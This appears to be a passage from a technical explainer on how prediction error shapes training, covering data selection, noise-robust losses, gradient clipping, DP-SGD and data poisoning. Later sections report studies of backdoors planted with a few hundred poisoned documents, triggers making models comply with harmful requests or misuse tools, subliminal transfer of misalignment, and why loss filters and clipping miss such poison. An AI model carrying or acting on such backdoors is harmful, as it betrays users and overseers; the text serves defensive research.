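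Another intervention reduced priming without changing the text. Sun and colleagues discarded the largest 8% of the weight updates. In PaLM 2, priming fell by a median of 96%, and memorisation was largely intact. So how well a model learns an example and how much that example affects its responses to other prompts can vary independently, even when the prediction error is the same.

Even when a text appeared only once every 20 batches, the relationship between surprise and priming was clear after three appearances. The relationship was much weaker when the text was in the models' prompt instead of their training data.

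### Difficult text in pretraining

These experiments insert one text into an already trained model. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked at ordinary text over whole pretraining runs. They measured how much each example's update reduced the squared distance between the current weights and the final ones. If $\Delta_k$ is the update from example $k$, $\Delta$ the update from its whole batch and $\theta^*$ the final weights, the example's contribution is

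$$2\,\Delta_k \cdot (\theta^* - \theta_t) - \Delta_k \cdot \Delta$$

The first term is large if the update points towards the final weights, and the second reduces the contribution more for larger updates. So an example with a large gradient can have a small or even negative contribution.

Nishida and colleagues applied this to 18 pretraining runs of the Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion weights. In their main analysis, of a model with 1.4 billion weights, they sorted texts into five equal groups by difficulty. In the middle of training, the hardest fifth accounted for about 25% of the total contribution, on a rescaled measure, and the easiest fifth for about 15%. Early and late in training, the groups contributed about equally. The share of examples that moved the model away from its final weights was at most about 1% for most of the first half of training, but rose to 8–10%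 near the end.

Difficult text thus had somewhat more influence, but only temporarily. This is only indirect evidence about prediction error, because Nishida and colleagues scored difficulty with the finished 12-billion-weight model instead of the model in training. They also calculated the updates as if the optimiser were SGD, although the Pythia models used an adaptive one. Finally, movement towards the final weights does not measure change in a particular behaviour. When they instead measured influence on the loss for specific kinds of text, the results depended heavily on the kind of text.

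### Subliminal learning

Small errors can have a large influence if the updates they produce all point the same way. If 10,000 updates each move the weights by 0.001 in the same direction, the weights end up a distance of 10 from where they started. If the directions are random, the distance is typically about 0.1.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which started from the same base model as the teacher, then named owls as its favourite animal much more often. Students also picked up misaligned behaviour from numbers written by a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, even though Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with negative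 associations as well.

The first-order formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that the student has weights $\theta_0$ and the teacher has $\theta_0 + \delta$, where the small difference $\delta$ contains the trait. On any input, the teacher's logits differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. The student's average error is the gap between its probabilities and the teacher's. One SGD step on that error moves the student's weights by some $\Delta\theta$, and its component in the teacher's direction is

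$$\Delta\theta \cdot \delta \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Var}_p(J\delta) \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the logit differences across tokens, weighted by the student's probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so on average the step moves the student towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a related theorem for a single small step.

The loss on these examples isn't necessarily low, because a number sequence is partly random. As with the coin tosses, the random part of the error cancels out over many examples, and the small difference between teacher and student remains. This difference isn't visible in an example's content or its loss.

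The argument requires the teacher and student to start from the same or very similar weights. Otherwise $\delta$ isn't a small change, and the same shift in the weights can have a different effect in each model. In the experiments, transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

Later work suggests that a few tokens cause most of the effect. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, identified the tokens at which teachers with different preferences would have made different predictions. These tokens were rare, but ignoring them during training removed most of the transfer. Paraphrasing the prompts also usually suppressed the transfer.

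## Choosing or skipping training examples by their error

Developers can use an example's error to decide whether to train on it. Some favour high-error examples because the model has little left to learn from the rest. This works when most of the high errors come from things the model could still learn. If most come from mistakes in the data, it works better to favour low-error examples, as other developers do, because badly predicted examples are often mislabelled or random. Neither policy reliably filters out harmful data, because models learn some planted examples faster than ordinary ones, and harmful text can be easy to predict from the start.

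### Importance sampling

Importance sampling trains more often on examples with large gradients, but shrinks each of their updates to compensate. Suppose that the software draws example $i$ out of $N$ with probability $r_i$ instead of $1/N$, and multiplies its gradient $g_i$ by $1/(N r_i)$. The average update is then

$$\sum_i r_i \cdot \frac{1}{N r_i}\, g_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i$$

which is the same as if every example had an equal chance. Only the variation around the average changes. If four examples give a weight slopes of 8, 2, 1 and 1, the average is 3, but no single draw gives 3. Now draw them with probabilities proportional to their slopes, which are 2/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12. The multipliers are 3/8, 3/2, 3 and 3, and every draw gives exactly 3.

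With many weights, gradients also differ in direction, so some variation remains. The expected squared length of an update, $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 / r_i$, is smallest when $r_i$ is proportional to the gradient norm $\|g_i\|$.

Computing every gradient norm would take more computation than it saves, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret first tried the loss as a substitute. A year later, their paper *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* (2018) replaced the loss with an upper bound on the gradient norm, calculated from the error vector. They argue that modern networks keep the other factors in the norm similar across examples. Their method uses uniform sampling when the gradient norms are nearly equal, as they are at the start of training. In the same amount of time, it lowered test errors by a relative 5% to 17%.

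Under plain SGD, importance sampling does not increase the average influence of a harmful example with high prediction error. The model trains on the example more often, but each update is scaled down to compensate.

### Training mainly on high-error examples

Selective backpropagation omits this compensation, so high-loss examples have more influence than they would in ordinary training. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *No Train No Gain*. The software computes the loss of every example in a large batch and ranks each loss against recent losses. It then keeps each example with a probability equal to its percentile raised to a power $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, an example at the 90th percentile has an 81% chance of being used in the update, and one at the median has a 25% chance.

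Kaddour and colleagues tested selective backpropagation on BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. After 24 hours of training on one graphics card, the validation loss was 2.18 with the method and 2.10 without it. The method brought no improvement even when they didn't count the time spent selecting examples.

Another approach is to remove the easy examples once, before the main training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed two scores for this. The GraNd score is an example's expected gradient norm at a given point in training, and the EL2N score is the expected length of its error vector. They averaged both over ten training runs. They justified the scores with a bound on a single training step. Removing an example changes how fast the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the removed example's gradient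 norm. An example with a low score therefore has a small effect in that step, but one with a high score may also have a small effect, because gradients can cancel.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Paul and colleagues could discard the half of the training images with the lowest EL2N scores without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they could discard a quarter with at most a 1% drop. But the highest-scoring images weren't the most useful. When they trained on only 40% of CIFAR-10, the best selection left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. After they gave 10% of the images random labels, the best selection left out more of the high-scoring images.

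The original paper also claimed that GraNd scores worked before any training. *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (Kirsch, 2023) confirmed the results for EL2N after 20 epochs but found that GraNd scores from untrained networks did no better than random selection. Kirsch traced the original result to a bug in Flax, a software library. When the code tried to load the network from step 0, Flax treated the zero as a missing value and loaded the latest version instead, so the scores came from trained networks. Paul and colleagues have since corrected the paper. Kirsch also found that the scores from untrained networks mostly reflected the length of the input vector. An untrained network is about equally wrong on every image, so the input accounts for most of the differences in gradient norm.

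A more extreme version of the policy is to train only on mistakes. Pache and van Rossum (2026), in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning*, trained a small network on handwritten digits and skipped every image it classified correctly, similar to Rosenblatt's perceptron rule. The network soon classified all the training images correctly, but with small learning rates it never reached the highest accuracies on new images. It stopped learning from an image as soon as the image was on the right side of the boundary between two classes, so a slight change to the image could put it on the wrong side. Further updates on correctly classified images would have moved the boundary away from them.

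Pache and van Rossum solved this by also training on every image that the network had ever got wrong. This version needed 50% to 80% fewer updates than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy. It saved no updates when they trained a network on CIFAR-10 from scratch, because the network got almost every image wrong in the first epochs. It did save updates when the network had already learned seven of the ten classes and had to learn the other three. The rule would be a poor choice for data with wrong labels, since a mislabelled example counts as a mistake from the beginning and stays in training permanently.

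### Training mainly on low-error examples

When some labels are wrong, it makes more sense to skip the high-loss examples. Networks tend to fit wrong labels late, as in Ren's experiment, so for part of training the mislabelled examples have the highest loss. Under the small-loss rule, a network trains only on the lowest-loss examples in each batch. In Co-teaching, a well-known version of this rule (Han et al., 2018), two networks select examples for each other so that neither just reinforces its own mistakes. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels randomised, Co-teaching reached about 74% accuracy, compared with about 49% for ordinary training.

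Kang and Hashimoto applied the same idea to text in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* (2020). They looked at flawed training data, such as a headline that mentions something that isn't in the article. A model that never makes things up gives such a detail a tiny probability, say 0.0001, so the loss on it is 9.2, and training pushes the model towards inventing details. Loss truncation trains on everything for a while, then drops the examples with the highest loss.

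In fine-tuning, developers can skip single tokens instead of whole examples. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu et al., 2025) found that models lost less of their ability on other tasks when trained on text written by a language model than on human-written answers. The generated text contained fewer improbable tokens, and masking improbable tokens in the human-written answers had a similar benefit. A perplexity cutoff of 2.5, for example, removes the loss on every token with a probability below 0.4. *ProFit* similarly ignores improbable tokens.

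Skipping the tokens a model predicts worst can remove what the developer wants to teach, such as a new company's name or a patient's unusual diagnosis.

### What a high error can mean

Suppose a model gives four answers a probability of 0.05 each. One is the correct solution to a difficult maths problem, one is a true fact about an obscure town, one is a wrong label, and one is part of a random access key. All four have a loss of 3.0 and a missing probability of 0.95. More training on similar problems would help with the maths. The fact is also worth learning, but the model can only learn it from the few texts that mention it. The model would learn nothing useful from the wrong label or the key, and no threshold on the error can separate these two from the others.

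A system that picks examples with high errors can therefore end up training mostly on noise. In *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026) let a program choose which of four groups of images a classifier should train on next. One group had predictable labels, and in the others 50%, 67% and 75% of the labels were random. When the program's reward was the prediction error, it chose the noisiest group far more often than the others, and the area under the classifier's loss curve was 23% larger than with uniform sampling. The increase was 7% when the reward was the squared gradient norm over all weights.

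Blad and colleagues' own score multiplies each example's gradient, weight by weight, by the running average of recent gradients. Random labels push the weights in inconsistent directions, so their gradients largely cancel out in this average, and the program no longer favoured the noisy groups. But the classifier didn't learn faster than with uniform sampling. The score also doesn't distinguish useful patterns from harmful ones, since both can push the weights steadily in one direction.

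### Subtracting the error of a reference model

RHO-LOSS, the method of Mindermann and colleagues, uses a second model to estimate how much of an example's error the model could learn to avoid. The goal is to find the example that would most improve predictions on a held-out dataset $H$ if the model trained on it. Let $D$ be the data that the model has already trained on. By Bayes' rule,

$$\ln P(H \mid D, x, y) = \ln P(H \mid D) + \ln P(y \mid x, D, H) - \ln P(y \mid x, D)$$

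The first term on the right is the same for every candidate. The other two are losses with their signs reversed, so the best example is the one with the largest difference

$$L(y \mid x; D) - L(y \mid x; D, H)$$

Computing the second loss exactly would require retraining a model after every step. Mindermann and colleagues replace it with the loss of a fixed reference model trained only on $H$. The reference model can be much smaller than the main model. The score is the main model's current loss minus the reference model's loss.

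| Example | Current probability | Current loss | Reference probability | Reference loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 2.48 |
| Mislabelled | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.41 |

Choosing by the difference selects the hard example, whereas choosing by high loss would select the mislabelled one and choosing by low loss would select the one the model already predicts well. The method would probably skip the fact about the obscure town, because the reference model is unlikely to predict it well either. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could neglect data about minority groups for this reason, although it could also favour such data because the main model learns the majority first.

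They compared several rules on CIFAR-10, each of which selected a tenth of the examples in a large batch. These are the final accuracies:

| Selection rule | Correct labels | 10% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87% | 85% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| Largest gradient norm | 61% | 23% |
| Gradient norm with importance sampling | 89% | 84% |
| Lowest reference loss | 60% | 62% |
| RHO-LOSS | 91% | 91% |

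Favouring high loss helped slightly when the labels were correct, though not on CIFAR-100, where it reached 42% accuracy and uniform sampling reached 54%. It did very badly when a tenth of the labels were wrong, because wrongly labelled examples alone could fill most of the selected tenth. Importance sampling also favoured examples with large gradients, but its smaller updates kept the wrong labels from dominating. Selecting the examples with the lowest loss under the reference model did badly with or without wrong labels, because it kept choosing images that the main model had already learned.

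The largest gain was on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million web images, many of them mislabeled. RHO-LOSS needed 2 epochs to match the best accuracy that uniform sampling reached in 50. The reference model was only 62% accurate.

Language models have benefited less consistently. In Kaddour and colleagues' test, RHO-LOSS didn't improve BERT. When they ignored the computation used for selection, it lowered the validation loss slightly, from 2.21 to 2.19, but the average score on language tasks fell from 77.8 to 77.2. *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023) explains that selection can require considerable computation because the main model has to process every candidate in the large batch to find the few it will train on. With ten candidates for each selected example, Kaddour and colleagues' training took about 5.3 times as long.

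In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had more success by scoring individual tokens. They first tracked the loss on about 320,000 tokens while a small model trained on web pages about mathematics. The loss stayed low for 51% of the tokens, stayed high for 11%, rose for 12% and fell for only 26%. They then trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of high-quality mathematical text and used it to score a collection of 14 billion tokens. The main model still took every token as input, but it trained to predict only the 60% or 70% for which its own loss minus the reference model's was largest.

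Compared with training on every token, this raised the average score on maths and science benchmarks from 21.6 to 38.1 for a model with 1.1 billion weights, and from 55.8 to 66.2 for one with 7 billion. Part of the gain probably comes from the quality of the reference data, which gave the method examples of good mathematical text. In a separate experiment without such data, the average improvement was at most 3.3%. *Token Cleaning* (2025) used a similar comparison between two models to drop uninformative tokens from fine-tuning data.

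### Error as a filter for harmful data

Harmful examples planted in training data often reach a low loss quickly, so developers can't rely on skipping high-loss examples to remove them. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li and colleagues studied image classifiers whose training data contained a backdoor, such as a small patch that always appears with the same wrong label. The networks learned to link the patch to the label much faster than they learned to recognise ordinary objects, because the patch is simple and its label never varies.

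Their defence therefore looks for examples with a low loss. Early in training, it reverses the gradient of any example whose loss falls below a threshold. This keeps the ordinary examples near the threshold, while the planted ones still fall below it. The defence then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss and later trains the network to predict them worse, which breaks the connection between patch and label. Li and colleagues tested it against ten kinds of attack and reported that the networks performed about as well as networks trained on clean data. The defence depends on the backdoor being easy to learn, so an attacker could try to weaken the defence with a trigger that the network learns more slowly.

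The small-loss rule can fail to remove such a backdoor. Nearly every example has a high loss at first, so methods like Co-teaching and loss truncation begin by training on everything. In the earlier calculation, a response with an initial probability of 0.001 reached 0.73 after ten exposures. If ten examples with the same trigger and response appear during this early phase, the loss on the next one is only about 0.31, and the filter keeps it. Filtering tokens by their loss under the original model, before fine-tuning, avoids this problem, but it also removes harmless new information that is equally improbable.

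Fluent harmful text is harder to catch, because its loss may never be high. For example, a fine-tuning set might contain code that builds a database query insecurely. Such code is common on the internet, so the model might give the insecure line a probability of 0.5 and a less common but safe alternative 0.05. A filter that skips improbable tokens would remove the safe line and keep the insecure one.

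A reference model can help exclude unwanted behaviour if its training data don't contain that behaviour. Suppose the current model gives an insult a probability of 0.01, and a reference model trained on polite text gives it 0.001. The current model's loss minus the reference model's is 4.6 − 6.9, or −2.3, so the method skips the insult. If 5% of the responses in the reference data contain the insult, the reference model gives it a probability of about 0.05, the difference is 1.6, and the method favours it. Both models might give the insecure line of code a probability of 0.5, and a method that keeps 60% of all tokens may not skip it when the difference is zero.

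For language models, the evidence supports using error to avoid wasted training, given a good reference model, and to limit forgetting during fine-tuning. Lin et al. and Kaddour et al. measured losses and benchmark scores, not whether a model picked up harmful behaviour. The most promising result for filtering may be that *Rho-1* needed a reference set only about 1/28 the size of the collection it helped to sort. People could check such a small set for harmful content much more thoroughly than a full training set.

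## Capping the effect of any single example

Developers can also train on every example but limit how much any one of them changes the model. They can use a loss whose gradient shrinks again when a prediction is very wrong, or cap the length of each example's gradient. Both approaches work best against scattered mistakes, such as random wrong labels. They give much less protection against planted examples that all teach the same behaviour, because the small effects of those examples can add up.

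### Losses with a small gradient for very wrong predictions

The simplest loss of this kind is the mean absolute error. It adds up the absolute values of the entries in the error vector, which gives twice the missing probability, $2(1-p_c)$. As with cross-entropy, the gradient at the correct logit is the product of two slopes. The loss changes with $p_c$ at a rate of −2, and $p_c$ changes with its logit at a rate of $p_c(1-p_c)$, so

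$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_c} = -2\,p_c(1-p_c)$$

The same steps for the other logits show that the whole gradient is the error vector multiplied by $2p_c$. The slope of −2 is constant, whereas cross-entropy's slope of $-1/p_c$ gets steeper as $p_c$ falls and cancels the flatness of the softmax. The gradient on the correct logit therefore has a magnitude of 0.5 when $p_c$ is 0.5, but only 0.0002 when $p_c$ is 0.0001.

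Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, wrote that mean absolute error treats every example equally, because its slope with respect to the probability of the labelled class is constant. Wang, Hua and Kodirov (2019), in *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning*, measured the gradient at the logits instead and concluded that the loss gives more weight to examples the model is uncertain about.

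The appeal of mean absolute error is a guarantee against random wrong labels. For any prediction, its losses for all $N$ possible labels add up to $2(N-1)$. If a fraction $r$ of the labels are replaced with a random other label, the expected loss is therefore

$$(1-r)L + \frac{r}{N-1}\big(2(N-1) - L\big) = \left(1 - \frac{rN}{N-1}\right)L + 2r$$

where $L$ is the loss with the right label. As long as $r$ is below $(N-1)/N$, the factor in front of $L$ is positive, and the model with the lowest loss on the clean labels also has the lowest loss on the noisy ones. With ten classes, this holds for up to 90% wrong labels.

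But training may not find that model. When Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, it reached at most 38.3% accuracy in 2,000 epochs with mean absolute error, compared with 39.9% after 7 epochs with cross-entropy. With 100 classes, the correct label starts with a probability of about 0.01, and at that probability the gradient on its logit is a fiftieth as large with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy.

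Their compromise, generalised cross-entropy, has a setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

$$L_q = \frac{1 - p_c^{\,q}}{q}, \qquad \nabla_z L_q = p_c^{\,q}\,(p - y)$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this loss becomes cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is half the mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used $q = 0.7$. The table shows the size of the gradient with respect to the correct logit.

| Probability of the correct token | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q = 0.7$ | $1 - p_c$ |
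|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |

They also tried a truncated version that, after an initial phase of training on all examples, gives no gradient when the probability is 0.5 or less. These are their test accuracies with 40% noise. In the middle column, the wrong labels followed a pattern, for example cats labelled as dogs and trucks as cars.

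| Loss | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, patterned | CIFAR-100, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.9% | 80.1% | 48.2% |
| Mean absolute error | 67.0% | 45.5% | 9.0% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 87.1% | 76.7% | 61.8% |
| Truncated version | 87.6% | 82.3% | 62.6% |

Generalised cross-entropy helped considerably when label errors were random, but it did worse than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 when the errors followed a pattern. Zhang and Sabuncu suggest that the networks came to assign these wrong labels high probability, so the loss, which gives little weight to improbable labels, no longer reduced their effect. Harmful training data usually resembles the patterned case because it teaches the same behaviour repeatedly.

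Keren and colleagues made a milder change, raising the missing probability to a power $k$. They required that a larger error never produce a smaller update, which they considered reasonable if nobody can tell which examples have wrong labels. With $k = 0.25$, a missing probability of 0.99 gives a push 1.8 times as large as a missing probability of 0.1, instead of 9.9 times. In a small network that read house numbers, this setting lowered the error rate from 16.9% to 16.2%. But it made the network's probabilities worse, more than doubling the test loss from 0.66 to 1.58.

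### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

A method for language models from 2025 has the same gradient as the last column of the first table. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply each token's cross-entropy loss by the probability the model gives that token. They call this Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The software treats the multiplier as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the result is

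$$p_c\,(p - y)$$

which is exactly the gradient of $1 - p_c$.

Wu and colleagues derived this method by rewriting ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. In that form, the reward for the correct token contains a factor of $1/p_c$, which they argue gives improbable tokens excessively large gradients. But the model produces such a token only with probability $p_c$, which cancels the factor on average, and the norm of the cross-entropy gradient at the logits never exceeds √2. The method more likely helps by reducing how much the model learns from improbable tokens than by preventing excessively large gradients.

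On mathematics, the benefit was large. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions and averaged their accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
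| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Dynamic Fine-Tuning also helped with programming. It raised one Qwen coding model's score on the HumanEval benchmark from 62.2 to 67.7, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 54.9. After training, the tokens that still had very low probability were mostly punctuation and connecting words such as "the" and "let". This fits the argument in *ProFit* that many improbable tokens are interchangeable wording.

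The drawback appears when the model has to learn something new. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that real people asked, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.1%. This is because multiplying each update by the token's current probability makes the model learn unlikely tokens very slowly. In the earlier example, ten exposures raised a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.73. With this multiplication, they raise it only to 0.00101.

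An improbable harmful response would be just as hard to learn. The method should also suppress bad behaviour that appears in a small share of otherwise similar examples. In the earlier example, where 5% of responses contain an insult, training with cross-entropy keeps the insult's probability at 5%. But the average of $1 - p_c$ is lowest when the model always gives the more common continuation, so minimising it pushes the insult's probability towards zero.

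But this protection depends on the harmful behaviour being improbable or in the minority. Suppose the insecure line of code from earlier has a probability of 0.5 and its safe alternative has a probability of 0.05. If each appears once, cross-entropy pushes up the safe line almost twice as hard as the insecure one, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes up the insecure line about five times as hard as the safe one. And if an insult always follows a particular trigger phrase, it is the most common continuation in that context, so the model minimises its loss by learning it completely.

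### Why clipping does not cure wrong labels

Clipping a gradient limits its length but doesn't make it shrink again for very wrong predictions. In *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) worked out the consequences for the simplest case, a linear model that sorts examples into two classes and trains on one example at a time. If all inputs have the same length, the gradient's length is proportional to the missing probability. If clipping then caps the gradient at its length for a missing probability of 0.5, an example with a missing probability of 0.6 and a mislabelled one with 0.9999 change the parameters by the same amount.

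Clipping here has the same effect as replacing the steep part of the loss with a straight line. A straight line still rises without limit, so the model can lower its total loss by moving towards badly mislabelled examples. Menon and colleagues prove that random label flips can make the best model under this loss no better than guessing, even on data that a line can separate perfectly. They chose worst-case datasets, and note that such severe failures are unlikely with real data and nonlinear networks. Clipping each example separately doesn't avoid the problem, since the proof is about single examples.

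Their remedy is to clip only one of the two slopes that make up the cross-entropy gradient. They limit $1/p_c$ to a maximum $\tau$ and leave the slope of the softmax alone. The push on the correct logit is then

$$\min\left(\frac{1}{p_c},\, \tau\right) p_c\,(1-p_c)$$

With $\tau = 10$, the push does not change for probabilities above 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 0.10 instead of 0.99, and at 0.0001 it is 0.001.

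In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, accuracy was 61.4% with ordinary cross-entropy, 56.7% with cross-entropy and clipped gradients, and 83.6% with the modified loss. With 60% flipped, clipping raised the accuracy of cross-entropy slightly, from 40.6% to 44.2%, but the modified loss reached 72.2%. The clipping applied to whole batches, not single examples.

### Clipping every example and adding noise

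Clipping each example separately has a different use. It limits how much anyone can learn from the finished model about a single training example. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, which dates from 2016. In each step, the software computes every example's gradient $g_i$ separately and shortens any that is longer than $C$. It then adds up the results, adds random Gaussian noise to every weight's total, and divides by the batch size $B$:

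$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\right) + \sigma C\,\xi\right)$$

Here $\xi$ is a list of random numbers with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise.

Each example's term has a length of at most $C$, so an example can directly move the weights by at most $\eta C/B$ in one step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a $C$ of 1 and a batch of 8, this limit is 0.00125. In the earlier batch of 8 with one extreme example, clipping the whole batch left a contribution of 0.99 from the extreme example and a combined 0.14 from the other seven. Clipping each example separately gives 0.125 and 0.7.

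If $k$ examples in the batch push in the same direction, they can move the weights by $k\eta C/B$. Even a small change in the weights also alters the gradients of all later examples, so the bound on a single step is of little use for predicting the final model.

The noise makes a guarantee about the whole run possible. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that are the same except that one example is missing from $D'$. For any set $S$ of possible trained models, differential privacy guarantees that

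$$P(\text{model from } D \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(\text{model from } D' \in S) + \delta$$

and the same with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much one example can change the odds of any outcome, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. $S$ could be the set of all models with a certain backdoor. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 2 and that such a model would emerge with a probability of 0.1% without the example. With the example, the probability is at most $e^2$ times as high, or about 0.74%.

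Applying the inequality once for each of $k$ examples raises the factor to $e^{k\varepsilon}$ and also increases the allowance $\delta$. In this case, the limit is 40% for three examples. For four it exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out. Keeping the joint factor for 250 examples at $e^2$ would require an $\varepsilon$ of 0.008, which takes far more noise or far less training.

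In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) used DP-SGD for the entire pretraining of a Google model with a billion weights. They guarantee an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They used batches of about 518,000 sequences to limit the effect of the noise. The guarantee applies to each copy of a repeated sequence separately, and their data mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

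Tests on about a million training samples found no sign that VaultGemma had memorised any of them, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had memorised some. But VaultGemma was much less capable than Gemma 3 at the same size. It answered 11.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 and 6.0% for GPT-2, a model from 2019. On HellaSwag, which tests common-sense completions, VaultGemma scored 39.1, Gemma 3 scored 61.0 and GPT-2 scored 47.9. Gemma 3 also differs in its training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. However, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also found that VaultGemma produced a larger share of inaccurate facts than every ordinary Gemma model in its comparison, including older ones. The method should make a model less accurate on facts that appear in only a few texts, because it strictly limits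 the effect of a few examples, whether they contain true statements or harmful ones.

### 250 poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents a backdoor needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. It was the largest published test of pretraining poisoning at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

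The poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the models' text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models.

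The result held for other behaviours. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo gave similar results.

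The attack took more poisoned examples in total to succeed when each poisoned batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that success depends on the number of successive training steps that include poison. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

Later work found that the number of poisoned examples needed varies. *SilentCall*, a 2026 study of backdoors that make an AI agent misuse its tools, confirmed in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. But no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that a more complex backdoor could survive clean training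 after pretraining, and that larger models were more susceptible. The backdoor succeeded much less often with a rare trigger than with an ordinary one.

*Homeopathic Learning* found a case in which the share of poisoned examples matters a great deal. A model trained only on 5,000 poisoned number sequences never answered in German, but adding clean examples made the backdoor work. In training sets of a fixed size, the model responded to the trigger in German most often, 58.7% of the time, when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and never when all of them were.

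Planting 250 documents is also harder than writing them, because most web pages never reach the final training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that an attacker who relies on website comments would have to target between 100,000 and a million pages, which could be done with automated posting.

### Why many small updates get past a cap

None of these attacks depends on one example having a very large effect. They work even though cross-entropy already limits every token's gradient at the logits to a length of √2. Clipping only removes the additional differences in gradient length that arise between the logits and the weights. If developers clip a poisoned example's gradient from length 4 to 1, its direct effect falls to a quarter, and the attacker needs roughly four times as many examples. To reduce the joint effect of 250 examples to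 that of one, developers would have to clip each gradient to 1/250 of its length. That limit would shrink equally large gradients from useful examples just as much.

Even with a cap on each example's effect, a model can learn a pattern that many examples support, because small updates in the same direction add up, as they do in subliminal learning. This lets the model learn useful patterns, but also a backdoor that is repeated across many examples.

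Ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so their gradients do little to cancel the poison's effect on how the model responds to it. Under plain SGD with a fixed batch size and learning rate, a poisoned document moves the weights by the same amount whether the rest of the training set contains a billion tokens or a hundred billion. This would explain why the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data in most of the experiments.

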